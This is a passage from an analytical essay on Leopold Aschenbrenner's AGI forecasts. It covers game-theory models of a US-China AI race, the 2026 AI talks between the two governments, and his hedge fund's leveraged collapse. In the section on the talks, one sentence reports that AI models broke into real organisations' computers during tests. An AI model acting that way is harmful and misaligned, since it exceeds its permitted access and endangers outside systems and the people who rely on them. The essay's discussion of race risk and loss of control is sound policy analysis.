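He had also become less confident of America's position. In the 2023 essay he thought that China was a few years behind and that export controls on chips might hold it back considerably. A year at OpenAI seems to have persuaded him that the American lead depended on the laboratories' security, which he thought was terrible. This change is more specific than a shift from caution to speed, and it fits the memo he wrote before he lost his job.

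### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's forecasts include dates and numbers, so people can check them. His spending forecasts are in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Goldman Sachs published its own projection of AI capital spending in *Tracking Trillions* (2026), using data from March of that year.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast, June 2024 | Goldman Sachs's projection, 2026 |
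|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $500 billion | $765 billion |
| 2027 | More than $1 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| 2028 | About $2 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 2030 | About $8 trillion | $1.58 trillion |

His $500 billion forecast turned out to be too low, though many people would have thought it absurd in 2024. His figure for 2027 looks about right. After that, his forecast quickly rises above Goldman Sachs's. He expected more spending in 2030 alone than the $7.6 trillion the bank projects for the six years from 2026 to 2031.

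Aschenbrenner's later figures may still prove more accurate than they look. Goldman Sachs starts from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future sales and works out how many buildings and how much power the chips will need. Aschenbrenner thought such estimates were far too cautious. In 2024 he mocked analysts for expecting Nvidia to take in $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025, when he expected more than $200 billion. But nothing can double every year for long, and $8 trillion would be a sizeable share of the world economy.

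He also predicted the size of data centres well. He expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to have the computing power of about a million H100 chips. OpenAI's planned system at Abilene, Texas, has about 400,000 newer chips, each roughly two and a half times as fast, which gives about the same total. But the spending and chips show only that companies believed in something like his forecast, not that the chips will produce AGI by 2027.

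The best test of that so far is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI's own help. That is well short of tenfold but still fits his schedule, because he expected the tenfold speed-up only in 2028, after full automation, and thought partial automation would help much less. A doubling by 2026 is harder to reconcile with slower forecasts, but it doesn't show that the next step will come on time.

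His political forecasts have done much worse than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the democracies had not formed a joint programme. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to start such a project. It had also loosened export controls, which makes it easier for China to get the chips it lacks.

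Aschenbrenner gave the project until 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong. He also expected the government to do very little until it suddenly did a great deal, as it had with COVID, so two years of little government action are only weak evidence against his forecast.

The project is more than a missed prediction, because he relies on it to explain how a lead would make anyone safer. It was supposed to secure the laboratories, keep their work from China and give somebody the authority to order a six-month delay. In 2024 he described leaving superintelligence to start-ups as close to "praying for the best". By May 2026 he had been mostly right about how fast companies would build, but they were still building separately and competing with one another.

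## Does racing a rival country make the outcome safer?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead of China that it could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion. His argument works only if a lead makes developers more careful and racing is a good way to gain that lead.

### What a lead does in a simple race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

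A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. The second team could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and would, because a 30% chance of success is better than letting a hated rival win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where the second team has nothing to gain by undercutting it, so the leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

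If e is 0.5, the second team gets something from the leader's success and is less willing to gamble. The leader can then afford a safety level of 0.4, which reduces the chance of disaster to 60%. When teams know each other's capabilities, the rule is:

leader's safety = lead / e

A larger lead does increase safety, as Aschenbrenner argues. But halving the enmity between rivals helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, and a national race could easily increase both. If a race widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38, out of a maximum of 1.

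Usually nobody knows in advance how big the lead will be. The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the precipice* to calculate the overall chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
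| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters much more to winning than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

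Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. In their model, two teams that know they are almost equally capable both cut their safety precautions almost to zero, while teams without this information have less reason to do so.

These percentages depend heavily on how much a team gains by cutting corners, so they aren't forecasts. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, skill would matter more, and the figures in the first row would fall to 0%, 33% and 42%.

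The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the American laboratories, since that would leave fewer teams. It gives less support to people who describe a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, because in the model the race is most dangerous when teams feel this way about their rivals winning. The model assigns capabilities at random, so it can't show whether a team should try to get ahead.

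### Would a rival let the leader finish?

In the model, a team that falls behind can only hurry or lose, but a country can also steal the leader's work, sabotage it or go to war.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is extremely dangerous if two assumptions behind the case for it are true. The first, which Aschenbrenner states outright, is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational and understand this.

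A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to stop it from retaliating. China would therefore have good reason to see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its survival. It might strike the data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep its progress secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety.

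This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead that would allow a pause is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack. Still, Chinese leaders could understand superintelligence well enough to compete for it without being sure enough to attack a nuclear power. To attack, they would have to believe that the American project was about to succeed, that they could stop it, and that the United States wouldn't respond with a much larger war. It would be hard to be confident of all three, so the danger of war is real but less certain than the argument suggests.

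If the same assumptions hold, the AI would be harder to control. If military power grew gradually, other countries could keep up or step in, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability. A sudden leap would also give researchers the least time to find out whether their methods still worked.

Even a fully obedient superintelligence would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner trusts America's constitutional checks and balances to prevent abuse. Katzke and Futerman doubt these would restrain a small group with so much power, especially if it had built the system quickly and in secret.

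Some people hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States can already use cyberattacks and other means to disrupt a rival's AI project. If each state expects the others to do so whenever a project becomes too threatening, none has much to gain by rushing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

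*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence of this kind as promising because it would slow both sides. But it argues that deterrence would probably only delay progress, and that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

Aschenbrenner's security plans call for data centres with no connection to the outside world. Such a data centre is much harder to steal from, which helps to preserve a lead, but it is also much harder to disrupt without bombing it. Good security doesn't reduce every danger of a race, but it is probably still worth having, because a country that can't protect its models won't keep its lead for long.

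*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

### Do both sides have to race?

People who favour racing often reply that racing may be dangerous, but the other side will race regardless. This would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is more like a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so.

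In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other side gets 0. The lone racer gets only 2 because it may start a war, lose control of its AI or lose its own democracy.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if:

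10p > 1 + p

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. So on these figures, an agreement could work even if neither country was very good at checking whether the other was keeping to it.

The result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If that value were 9, the United States would need to be at least 50% confident that China was holding back to justify holding back too. If it were 12, the United States would do better to race whatever China did. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable and that an American victory could protect freedom, so he would surely choose a much higher number than 2. The two sides therefore disagree more about how good winning would be than about game theory.

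Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control of its own. It will then go ahead. But if it became convinced that China's chance was only 5%, it would do better to wait.

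What each side believes about the other therefore matters a great deal, and public statements can change it. In 2024, as Katzke and Futerman point out, Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read this and Aschenbrenner's essay might reasonably conclude that the United States was already racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" and worries that talking about it could help make it real.

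Critics also question China's aims. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found American laboratories use enormous amounts of computing to get the best possible performance, while Chinese companies aim for cheaper, more efficient models. This is some evidence that China isn't putting everything into reaching superintelligence first. But American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, so they may be economising because they have to. And a country that doesn't want a race now might join one later if it saw what it could lose.

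In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks people exaggerate what a small lead in AI models would achieve, because military power also depends on factories, energy, engineers, minerals, allies and money. He still agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

A treaty on all AI would be almost impossible to enforce, because military and civilian AI look alike and companies and armies both use it widely. Inspectors would also learn things that each side wanted to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but think a ban on building superintelligence would be easier to check. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into the chips could provide further checks.

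The weakness of this proposal is that companies also use huge data centres for ordinary products. A satellite can show the building, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with far fewer chips. It would be harder still if AI systems could do most of the research, because a country might then make its most dangerous advances in buildings it already had.

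Katzke and Futerman think that fear of a mutually disastrous race might be enough to make countries keep their agreements. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has argued that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to launch an airstrike on a data centre that violates it. Fear is more likely to be enough if neither side is close to finishing, because the temptation to break an agreement and finish first grows as less work remains.

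Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that countries could nevertheless choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. The 2026 talks between the United States and China were a small test of how far the two governments were willing to go towards an agreement.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They made modest progress in September, when officials held a first AI dialogue as part of their economic talks and Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit.

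Afterwards both governments published short statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

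The passages on AI are only a few sentences long. They don't limit model training, provide for inspections or define an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought that working groups and crisis channels could keep problems from getting worse.

The incident channel could be quite useful. Anthropic has reported that American models broke into real organisations' computers during tests in 2026. If a model accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, China might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick, believable explanation through the channel could prevent a dangerous response. But the channel does nothing to stop either country from building more powerful AI as fast as it can.

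Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

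Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how this agreement would work. It could mean that a person must approve every strike, or only that a general must approve the system beforehand. Either way, the agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a country could keep it while racing to superintelligence.

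Aschenbrenner called a treaty fanciful, and nothing the two governments announced in 2026 comes close to one. But they did agree to keep talking, which would be surprising if both sides considered a race to the finish their only choice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less mistrust would also make the race safer, even without a treaty.

Some measures that widen the American lead also increase mistrust. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries still disagreed about AI chips and export controls after the Shenzhen meeting. Controls that hold China back might make the United States safer if they add enough to its lead, but they also give China a reason to think the United States wants to dominate it.

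### How much lead is there to spend?

The American lead was small in 2026, though estimates varied. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in reporting a small gap, but Bloomberg's figures had also been falling.

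Percentages don't show how long it would take China to catch up. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag for models that anyone can download. By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

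A six-month pause would turn a four-month American lead into a two-month Chinese lead, or cut a nine-month American lead to three months. Both leads are far shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for. Laboratories may have better unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

This is the best argument against pausing alone. Leavy (2026) makes it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, against Amodei, who had called in September for AI companies to slow down. Amodei doesn't want to give up the American lead either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and says authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants American companies to improve their models more slowly while the government talks to China and keeps its export controls.

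In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. But that is longer than the lead over China of four to nine months, so his plan requires China to slow down too or fall further behind.

China might fall behind if it lost access to American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how big the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers have their own chips, researchers and data, but they also benefit from smuggled chips, spying, RL environments they have bought, and distillation from American models. If half of China's progress came from such sources and the United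 States could cut them off, a six-month pause would shrink the American lead by about three months instead of six. Nobody knows the real share, but American companies can take steps against distillation.

A company that paused alone would also lose ground to its American competitors long before China overtook the United States. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, though he says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help. A national lead does little for safety unless someone can stop companies from using it up by racing one another.

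How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose a national effort brings American AGI forward by a year but adds only six months to the lead over China. Even if developers spend all six extra months on safety, they will still launch AGI six months sooner than without the effort. This could be worthwhile if Bostrom is right that safety research goes much faster once researchers have the real system to study. But better security and limits on distillation could extend the lead without making AGI arrive sooner.

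## What happens when people who forecast AGI also invest in it?

Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the AGI race he wrote about. His hedge fund, named after his essay *Situational Awareness*, should make a great deal of money if American companies build as fast as the essay predicts, and would probably lose a great deal if there were a long pause. Other people who study AI risk own similar stakes, and some of them think investing is the responsible thing to do.

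### What the fund bought

According to Fortune (2026), the first investors were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who now work on AI at Meta. The Swiss financial firm Syz Group puts the starting sum at $225 million.

The blogger kiankyars (2026) reconstructed the fund's history, mostly from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. At the end of 2024 the fund reported shares in six companies, worth $254.8 million. Three produced electricity, and the others made chips or equipment for data centres. Over the next year the fund added data-centre companies, makers of memory and optical parts, and bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the large power connections that data centres need.

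Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to run short of power and computing, so he invested in companies that owned these resources. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that he also bet against software companies such as Adobe. These bets were much more specific than a bet that AI would keep improving.

Aschenbrenner's fund did very well for a while. By June 2026 it was up more than 1,000% after fees since its launch, and its stake in Anthropic made up about a fifth of its assets, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* (2026). Aschenbrenner then reported a return of 439% for the first half of the year. The firm had eight employees, only four of whom worked on investments.

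### The July sale

In July 2026 investors began to worry about AI companies' spending and borrowing costs. Shares in several of the fund's holdings fell sharply, including the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*).

The fund had bought many of its shares with bank loans. When such shares fall, the bank can make a margin call, demanding more collateral or repayment of some of the loan. On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that it seemed a particularly good time to add money, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). Within a week he was selling shares to meet margin calls and had begun negotiating to sell some of the Anthropic stake.

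Citadel, billionaire Ken Griffin's investment firm, rescued the fund. Negotiations lasted through the night and ended just before the market opened on Thursday, 30 July, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Citadel bought the public shares that the fund had financed with loans, at a reported 10% discount, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s crisis investing playbook back in focus after AI hedge fund rescue*. The fund kept its private holdings. Knab (2026), in *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits*, reports that shares in the fund's portfolio rose the same day and that by late August Citadel had sold most of what it bought at a large profit.

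Aschenbrenner told investors "We let you down this month" in a letter that Sen and Saini (2026) quote. He put the July loss at 67% and compared the squeeze to a bank run. He blamed some of the damage on short sellers, who profit when a share falls, and said the fund had repaid all its borrowing.

Even so, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. An investment of $100 on 1 January was worth $539 at the end of June and about $189 three months later. The same amount invested on 1 July was worth $35 by the end of September.

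By November Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about borrowing again and considering raising more money in 2027. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that neither plan was final, and that the firm had grown to about 30 employees and was looking for a chief risk officer. Borrowing again would be a quick reversal, but it wouldn't break a promise, because in July he had said only that he would run the public portfolio without loans while the firm learned from what had happened.

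BigGo Finance quotes his new rule: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." By "existential risk" he meant the risk of ruining the fund. Many of his former colleagues in AI safety would apply the same rule to superintelligence.

### Why the reported figures disagree

News reports have given the fund's size as anything from under $10 billion to $45 billion in 2026. Most of these figures are probably correct, but they measure different things.

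Much of the confusion comes from the 13F, a form on which large American investment managers list certain holdings every quarter. It covers mostly American-listed shares and some options. It leaves out private companies, many foreign shares, cash, and short sales, which are bets that a share's price will fall.

A 13F also reports an option at the value of the underlying shares. If a fund pays $300 for the right to sell 100 shares that trade at $50 each, the form lists $5,000. This kind of option, called a put, gains value when the shares fall, but it still adds to the form's total.

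*Inside Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) gives a total of $13.68 billion for 31 March, 148% more than three months earlier. More than half of that, $8.46 billion, was puts on chip companies, which gain value when those companies' shares fall. Without puts, the total fell by about 5%, from $5.51 billion to $5.22 billion.

The opposite mistake followed in November, when Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, reported the 92% fall in the fund's disclosed holdings as a 92% loss of its value. The fund had lost 65% that quarter. The rest of the fall came largely from the sale to Citadel, because shares a fund has sold disappear from the form even if it received a fair price for them. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) warns that the fall may not be a retreat.

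| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1.76 billion, March 2026 | Money that investors had paid into the main fund | kiankyars |
| $9.28 billion, March 2026 filing | Everything the fund owned, before subtracting debts | kiankyars |
| $13.68 billion, 31 March 2026 | American-listed shares plus the shares underlying its options | *Inside Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* |
| More than $20 billion, June 2026 | Probably investors' capital, including their gains | Quiver Quantitative |
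| $45 billion, start of July 2026 | Probably everything the fund owned, including what it bought with loans | NDTV |
| About $10 billion, end of July 2026 | What was left once the loans were gone | NDTV |

The reports seldom say whether they have subtracted loans, but the fund's returns make it possible to check. If the fund ended July with $10 billion and no debt after losing 67%, it must have started the month with about $30 billion of investors' capital. The June figure gives nearly the same answer. The fund was up about 270% for the year at the end of May and 439% a month later, so capital of $20 billion would have grown to about $29 billion. That would mean about $15 billion of the $45 billion was borrowed.

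The Free Press says the fund lost roughly $35 billion, which is the fall in its assets. On these figures, about $15 billion of that was the banks' money. The investors lost about $20 billion, nearly all of it paper profit from the previous two years.

The reports also differ on how much of the fund was in private companies. In mid-November its assets were mostly private, but a week later Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gave the split as 70% public and 30% private. The split changed because Anthropic, the fund's biggest private holding, listed its shares, which made the fund's estimated $5 billion stake a public holding.

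### How borrowing multiplies a loss

Leverage is the value of a fund's assets divided by its investors' capital. According to NDTV, some banks offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, which would have meant leverage of 5 to 6. If the estimates above are right, the fund as a whole borrowed far less, because $45 billion of assets on $30 billion of capital is leverage of 1.5.

Suppose a fund has $1 of capital, borrows $3 and buys $4 of shares. If the shares fall by 15%, they are worth $3.40. The fund still owes $3, so its capital is down to $0.40. A 15% fall has destroyed 60% of the capital, and leverage has risen to:

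3.40 / 0.40 = 8.5

The fund is now in much more danger than before, although it hasn't bought anything. Another fall of 12% would wipe it out. To get leverage back to 4, it has to sell $1.80 of shares, more than half of what it holds, leaving $1.60. If a buyer insists on a 10% discount, the sale costs another $0.18, nearly half of the remaining capital. Large sales also push prices down further, which can lead to more margin calls.

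Now suppose the shares recover completely. An investor who never borrowed is back to $1. The fund sold $1.80 of shares, so even if it sold them without a discount, it gains only $0.28 on the $1.60 it kept. It ends with $0.68, a loss of 32%. This is why The Decoder attributes the loss to leverage. Some of the shares did rebound right after the fund had to sell.

Strong beliefs make this kind of accident more likely. In *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026), the finance professor Aswath Damodaran argues that conviction leads investors to concentrate their money and borrow more, so a bad month can ruin them. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to bet, and going "full Kelly" means betting the whole amount it recommends.

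The Kelly rule gives the size of bet that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the rule is to stake 20% of the gambler's money each time. But if the real chance is 55%, staking 20% produces no long-run growth, and at 52% the money shrinks over time. A gambler with the advantage in every bet can therefore lose money by slightly overestimating that advantage, and Aschenbrenner could likewise have been right about the direction of AI but borrowed too much.

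### What the loss says about AGI

The fund needed more than fast progress in AI. Companies had to keep buying chips and power, the fund's holdings had to earn more than investors already expected, and the banks had to be patient. In July the banks lost patience and investors doubted the profits, although AI companies were still building. Dubach notes that Meta has ordered ten gas power plants for one planned data centre, the kind of construction Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024.

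AGI could arrive in 2027 and data-centre shares could still fall, for instance if companies had built too many data centres or a cheaper kind of chip replaced the old ones. So the loss is very weak evidence against his forecast, just as the 439% gain was very weak evidence for it. Shares in a memory-chip maker can rise fivefold because its customers want more memory next year, whether or not they ever build AGI.

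The loss is better evidence about Aschenbrenner's judgement. He forecast a long trend well but badly misjudged what could happen along the way. His letter of 24 July was right that some of the shares were cheap, but he seems not to have seen how close he was to having to sell them. Others had noticed the risk. Barclays turned the fund away because it was so concentrated in one sector, according to NDTV, and Jefferies had declined to work with it because of concerns about its hedging.

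He also soon returned to the same kind of bet. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, which draws on a CNBC report, lists a stake of more than $440 million in the data-centre company SharonAI at the end of September. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept its shares through October, it lost about $255 million, or about 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. A fund that hasn't borrowed can survive a loss of that size.

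### Other people with stakes

Carl Shulman has a larger role at the fund than the title of research director suggests. A March 2026 filing lists him as owning at least 25% but less than 50% of the firm that manages the fund, according to kiankyars, and an August 2025 filing lists him as its co-portfolio manager. Aschenbrenner owned between 50% and 75% of the firm. Owners of a management firm usually receive a share of the fund's profits as a fee, so both men probably had a lot of money at stake in the price of AI shares. Shulman is also one of the forecasters other safety researchers have relied on longest.

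Fees of this kind can encourage risk-taking. Suppose managers take 20% of any profit, a common rate among hedge funds, and make a $1 billion bet that is equally likely to gain or lose half its value. They collect $100 million if it wins and owe nothing if it loses, so on average the bet earns them $50 million and costs their investors the same amount. Managers with plenty of their own money in the fund have less reason to gamble. The firm and people connected with it owned about 4% of Aschenbrenner's fund.

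The Mechanize founders owned shares in their company. At the April 2026 valuation of $500 million, before the Google deal, even a 5% holding would have been worth $25 million on paper. The company's backers held smaller stakes. One of them, Dwarkesh Patel, asks guests when AGI will come, and some of those guests, including Erdil, have run a company Patel invested in. Another backer, Marcus Abramovitch, is an investor and donor active in effective altruism.

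When the fund collapsed, Aschenbrenner was two days from marrying the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. NDTV's account doesn't suggest that she told him anything she shouldn't have. But readers of his views on how Anthropic compares with its rivals, or on whether governments should slow it down, would reasonably want to know about both the marriage and the $5 billion.

### The case for owning AI shares

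Some people see their worry about AI as a reason to own AI shares. This argument is known as mission hedging, and the economist Brigitte Roth Tran has made it for charitable endowments. For example, a charity that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares. If people smoke more, the charity will have more work to do and more money to do it with.

Let R be what each $1 invested grows to, and M the amount of good that a dollar does when the investor finally spends it. The expected good from investing $1 is:

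E[M × R] = E[M] × E[R] + Cov(M, R)

E means the average over all possible outcomes. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the investment tends to pay well when money is most useful. An ordinary investor cares mostly about E[R], but someone who plans to spend the money on AI safety should also care about the covariance.

In the example below, there is a 25% chance that AI progresses quickly. If it does, AI shares do very well, and a dollar spent on safety does four times as much good as it would if AI progressed slowly.

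| | AI moves fast (25%) | AI moves slowly (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in an ordinary fund becomes | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| $1 in AI shares becomes | $2.80 | $0.60 | $1.15 |
| Good done by each dollar | 4 | 1 | 1.75 |

The ordinary fund makes slightly more money on average. It does 1.75 × 1.20 = 2.10 units of good, and its covariance is zero because it pays the same in both cases. The AI shares do:

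1.75 × 1.15 + 1.24 = 3.25

The covariance of 1.24 more than makes up for the lower return.

However, money may not be more useful when AI moves fast. If AI goes from matching researchers to far surpassing them within a year, a charity might not have time to hire anyone. Many other donors own AI shares or work for AI companies, so they would be richer too and might already have funded the best projects. Suppose each dollar does 0.5 units of good if AI moves fast and 1 if it moves slowly. The ordinary fund then does 1.05 units of good and the AI shares do 0.80. The AI shares are now the worse choice because the covariance is negative.

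Share prices may also fail to follow AI progress. In October 2026, shares in the data-centre company IREN fell 41% and shares in Nebius fell 35%, according to Hedgeweek, even though METR estimates that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by then. Someone who held these shares to profit from faster AI progress would have lost over a third of their value that month. Borrowing to buy shares makes this worse, because a hedge against events in 2028 is useless if a bank forces the owner to sell in 2026.

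Buying AI shares could also speed up AI. An investor who buys shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company, though a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later. When a private company sells new shares, it receives the money directly. According to Quiver Quantitative, the fund has invested this way alongside the trading firm Jane Street in MatX, which designs AI chips, and Fluidstack, which supplies computing power. Mission hedging is easier to defend for existing shares than for new ones.

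The argument also depends on what investors do with their profits. By March 2026, 93 investors had put money into Aschenbrenner's main fund, and they can spend their gains however they like. The fund could be a hedge only for those who give their profits to safety work.

### What a stake does to a forecast

A 1% rise in a $5 billion stake in Anthropic is worth $50 million to Aschenbrenner's fund, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. Investors followed his filings closely, so an essay or interview in which he sounded confident might plausibly move prices by 1%.

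Several former OpenAI colleagues regard Leopold Aschenbrenner as a lucky novice who repackaged hype as a pitch for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). They have some reason to be suspicious, since one company register says the fund's legal entity was created on 6 May 2024, about a month before he published *Situational Awareness*. But he had already written in 2023 about China, the race to AGI and the chance of solving alignment, so he seems to have built the business on views he already held rather than invented them to sell it.

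A financial stake can also make a forecaster more careful. Commentators rarely suffer for being wrong, while an investor who expects AGI too soon can lose a fortune. But this gives investors a reason to hold accurate beliefs, not to share them. An investor who spots an undervalued company gains most by keeping quiet until they have bought the shares, and then persuading everybody else that the company is worth more.

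A financial stake can push forecasts in either direction. A hedge fund that owns AI shares benefits if people expect AGI soon. Mechanize sold practice tasks for AI models, so it benefited if laboratories believed that their models still needed years of practice. Erdil's forecasts of a long wait for AGI therefore suited Mechanize, though he had made them well before the company existed. Researchers without shares have incentives too, since a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money if donors think AGI is close and dangerous.

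The conflict of interest may be a bigger problem for policy advice than for forecasts. People can eventually check a forecast that AGI is likely by 2028, but they will never see exactly what a pause would have done if the forecaster argues against one and it doesn't happen. A pause would probably cut the value of nearly everything Aschenbrenner's fund owns. He opposed a pause before the fund had bought anything, but changing his mind now would cost him a lot of money.

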